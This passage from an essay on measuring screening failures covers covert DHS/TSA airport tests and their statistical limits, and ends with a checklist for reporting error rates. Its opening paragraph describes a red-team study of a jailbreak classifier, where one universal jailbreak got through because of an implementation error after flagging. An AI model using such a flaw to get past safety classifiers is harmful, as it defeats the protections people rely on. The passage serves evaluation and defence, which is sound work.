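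Deciding what counts as a failure also requires judgement. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the automated grading, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied. They also discounted one apparent universal jailbreak because an implementation error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a test of the product should count it because a real attacker could have used the same error.

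### Covert tests at airports

Airport inspectors can measure false negatives directly by carrying known threats through a working checkpoint. In June 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas et al.) reported leaked results from the US Department of Homeland Security, whose undercover teams got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

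If the 70 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 88% to 99%, so 70 attempts are enough to show that a checkpoint misses most of these threats. When a system rarely fails, its failure rate is still very uncertain after 198,000 attempts.

John Roth, the department's inspector general, told Congress that the auditors who ran the tests had no "specialized background or training", according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. Trained attackers might therefore have done at least as well. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Roth also said covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had shown similar results. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the screening failures.

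The inspector general's teams tested the checkpoints again in 2017, but the results are classified. When ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark", according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* (2017). Without knowing the number and type of tests, outsiders cannot tell whether screening had improved since 2015 or the testers had used different items at different airports. Smith (2017), in *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, reported that the tests found weaknesses in the screeners, the equipment and the procedures, so retraining screeners could solve only part of the problem.

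The failure rate in the latest tests is not public. The inspector general issued a classified report on them on 1 November 2025, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Investigators questioned whether the scanners could support the policy, introduced that July, of letting passengers keep their shoes on. A detection rate measured under the old rules would not have revealed any such problem.

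Keeping such findings secret makes sense, because attackers could use a published failure rate to judge their chances. In this case, secrecy also obstructed repairs. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. By March 2026, the inspector general had still received no evidence that anyone had carried out his recommendations.

### What a covert test can show

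A covert test measures how often the whole checkpoint catches a particular threat carried by a particular kind of tester. It does not measure how many harmless passengers the checkpoint stops, how many attackers it deters, or how often real attackers come.

Testing also has to stay covert. According to a 2019 GAO audit, a contractor repeated tests that TSA's local staff had run at their own airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA concluded that the local results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because staff had failed to keep the tests secret. TSA then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. Their results agreed well enough with the local ones for checked baggage but not for passenger checkpoints.

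Running more tests does not correct the bias that arises when screeners know a test is coming. GAO analysed 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year. With that many independent tests, random error in the overall detection rate would be less than one percentage point, but any such bias would remain.

TSA's inspection office does more to avoid the problem. It chooses airports at random, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round, because word spreads quickly among screeners. For one type of concealed explosive, it ran 280 tests at larger airports. If those tests were independent, the detection rate would have a margin of error of at most six percentage points. The office requires a confidence interval for every detection rate it reports.

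The choice of threats limits what the tests can show, as the choice of AdvBench did. TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for trusted travellers. Only one of the 30 test scenarios that its operations office planned for the 2017 fiscal year used such a lane. A high average detection rate across the 30 would have been weak evidence that TSA could detect an attacker who chose that route.

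### What a credible report of error rates states

- the number of failures and the number of trials, with a confidence interval, and whether the trials were independent
- both error rates at the same threshold, for the version of the screen that is actually in use
- the source of the benign items, and the base rate used to calculate precision
- how the testers chose the harmful items, whether those items are newer than the training data, and whether anyone used them to set the threshold
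- who labelled the items, and how often a second check found the labels wrong
- what the adaptive testers knew, how long they worked, what they could earn, and how soon the first of them succeeded
- failures found outside the official test, including those caused by faulty software or procedures
- any changes to the screen, its rules or the known attacks since the test
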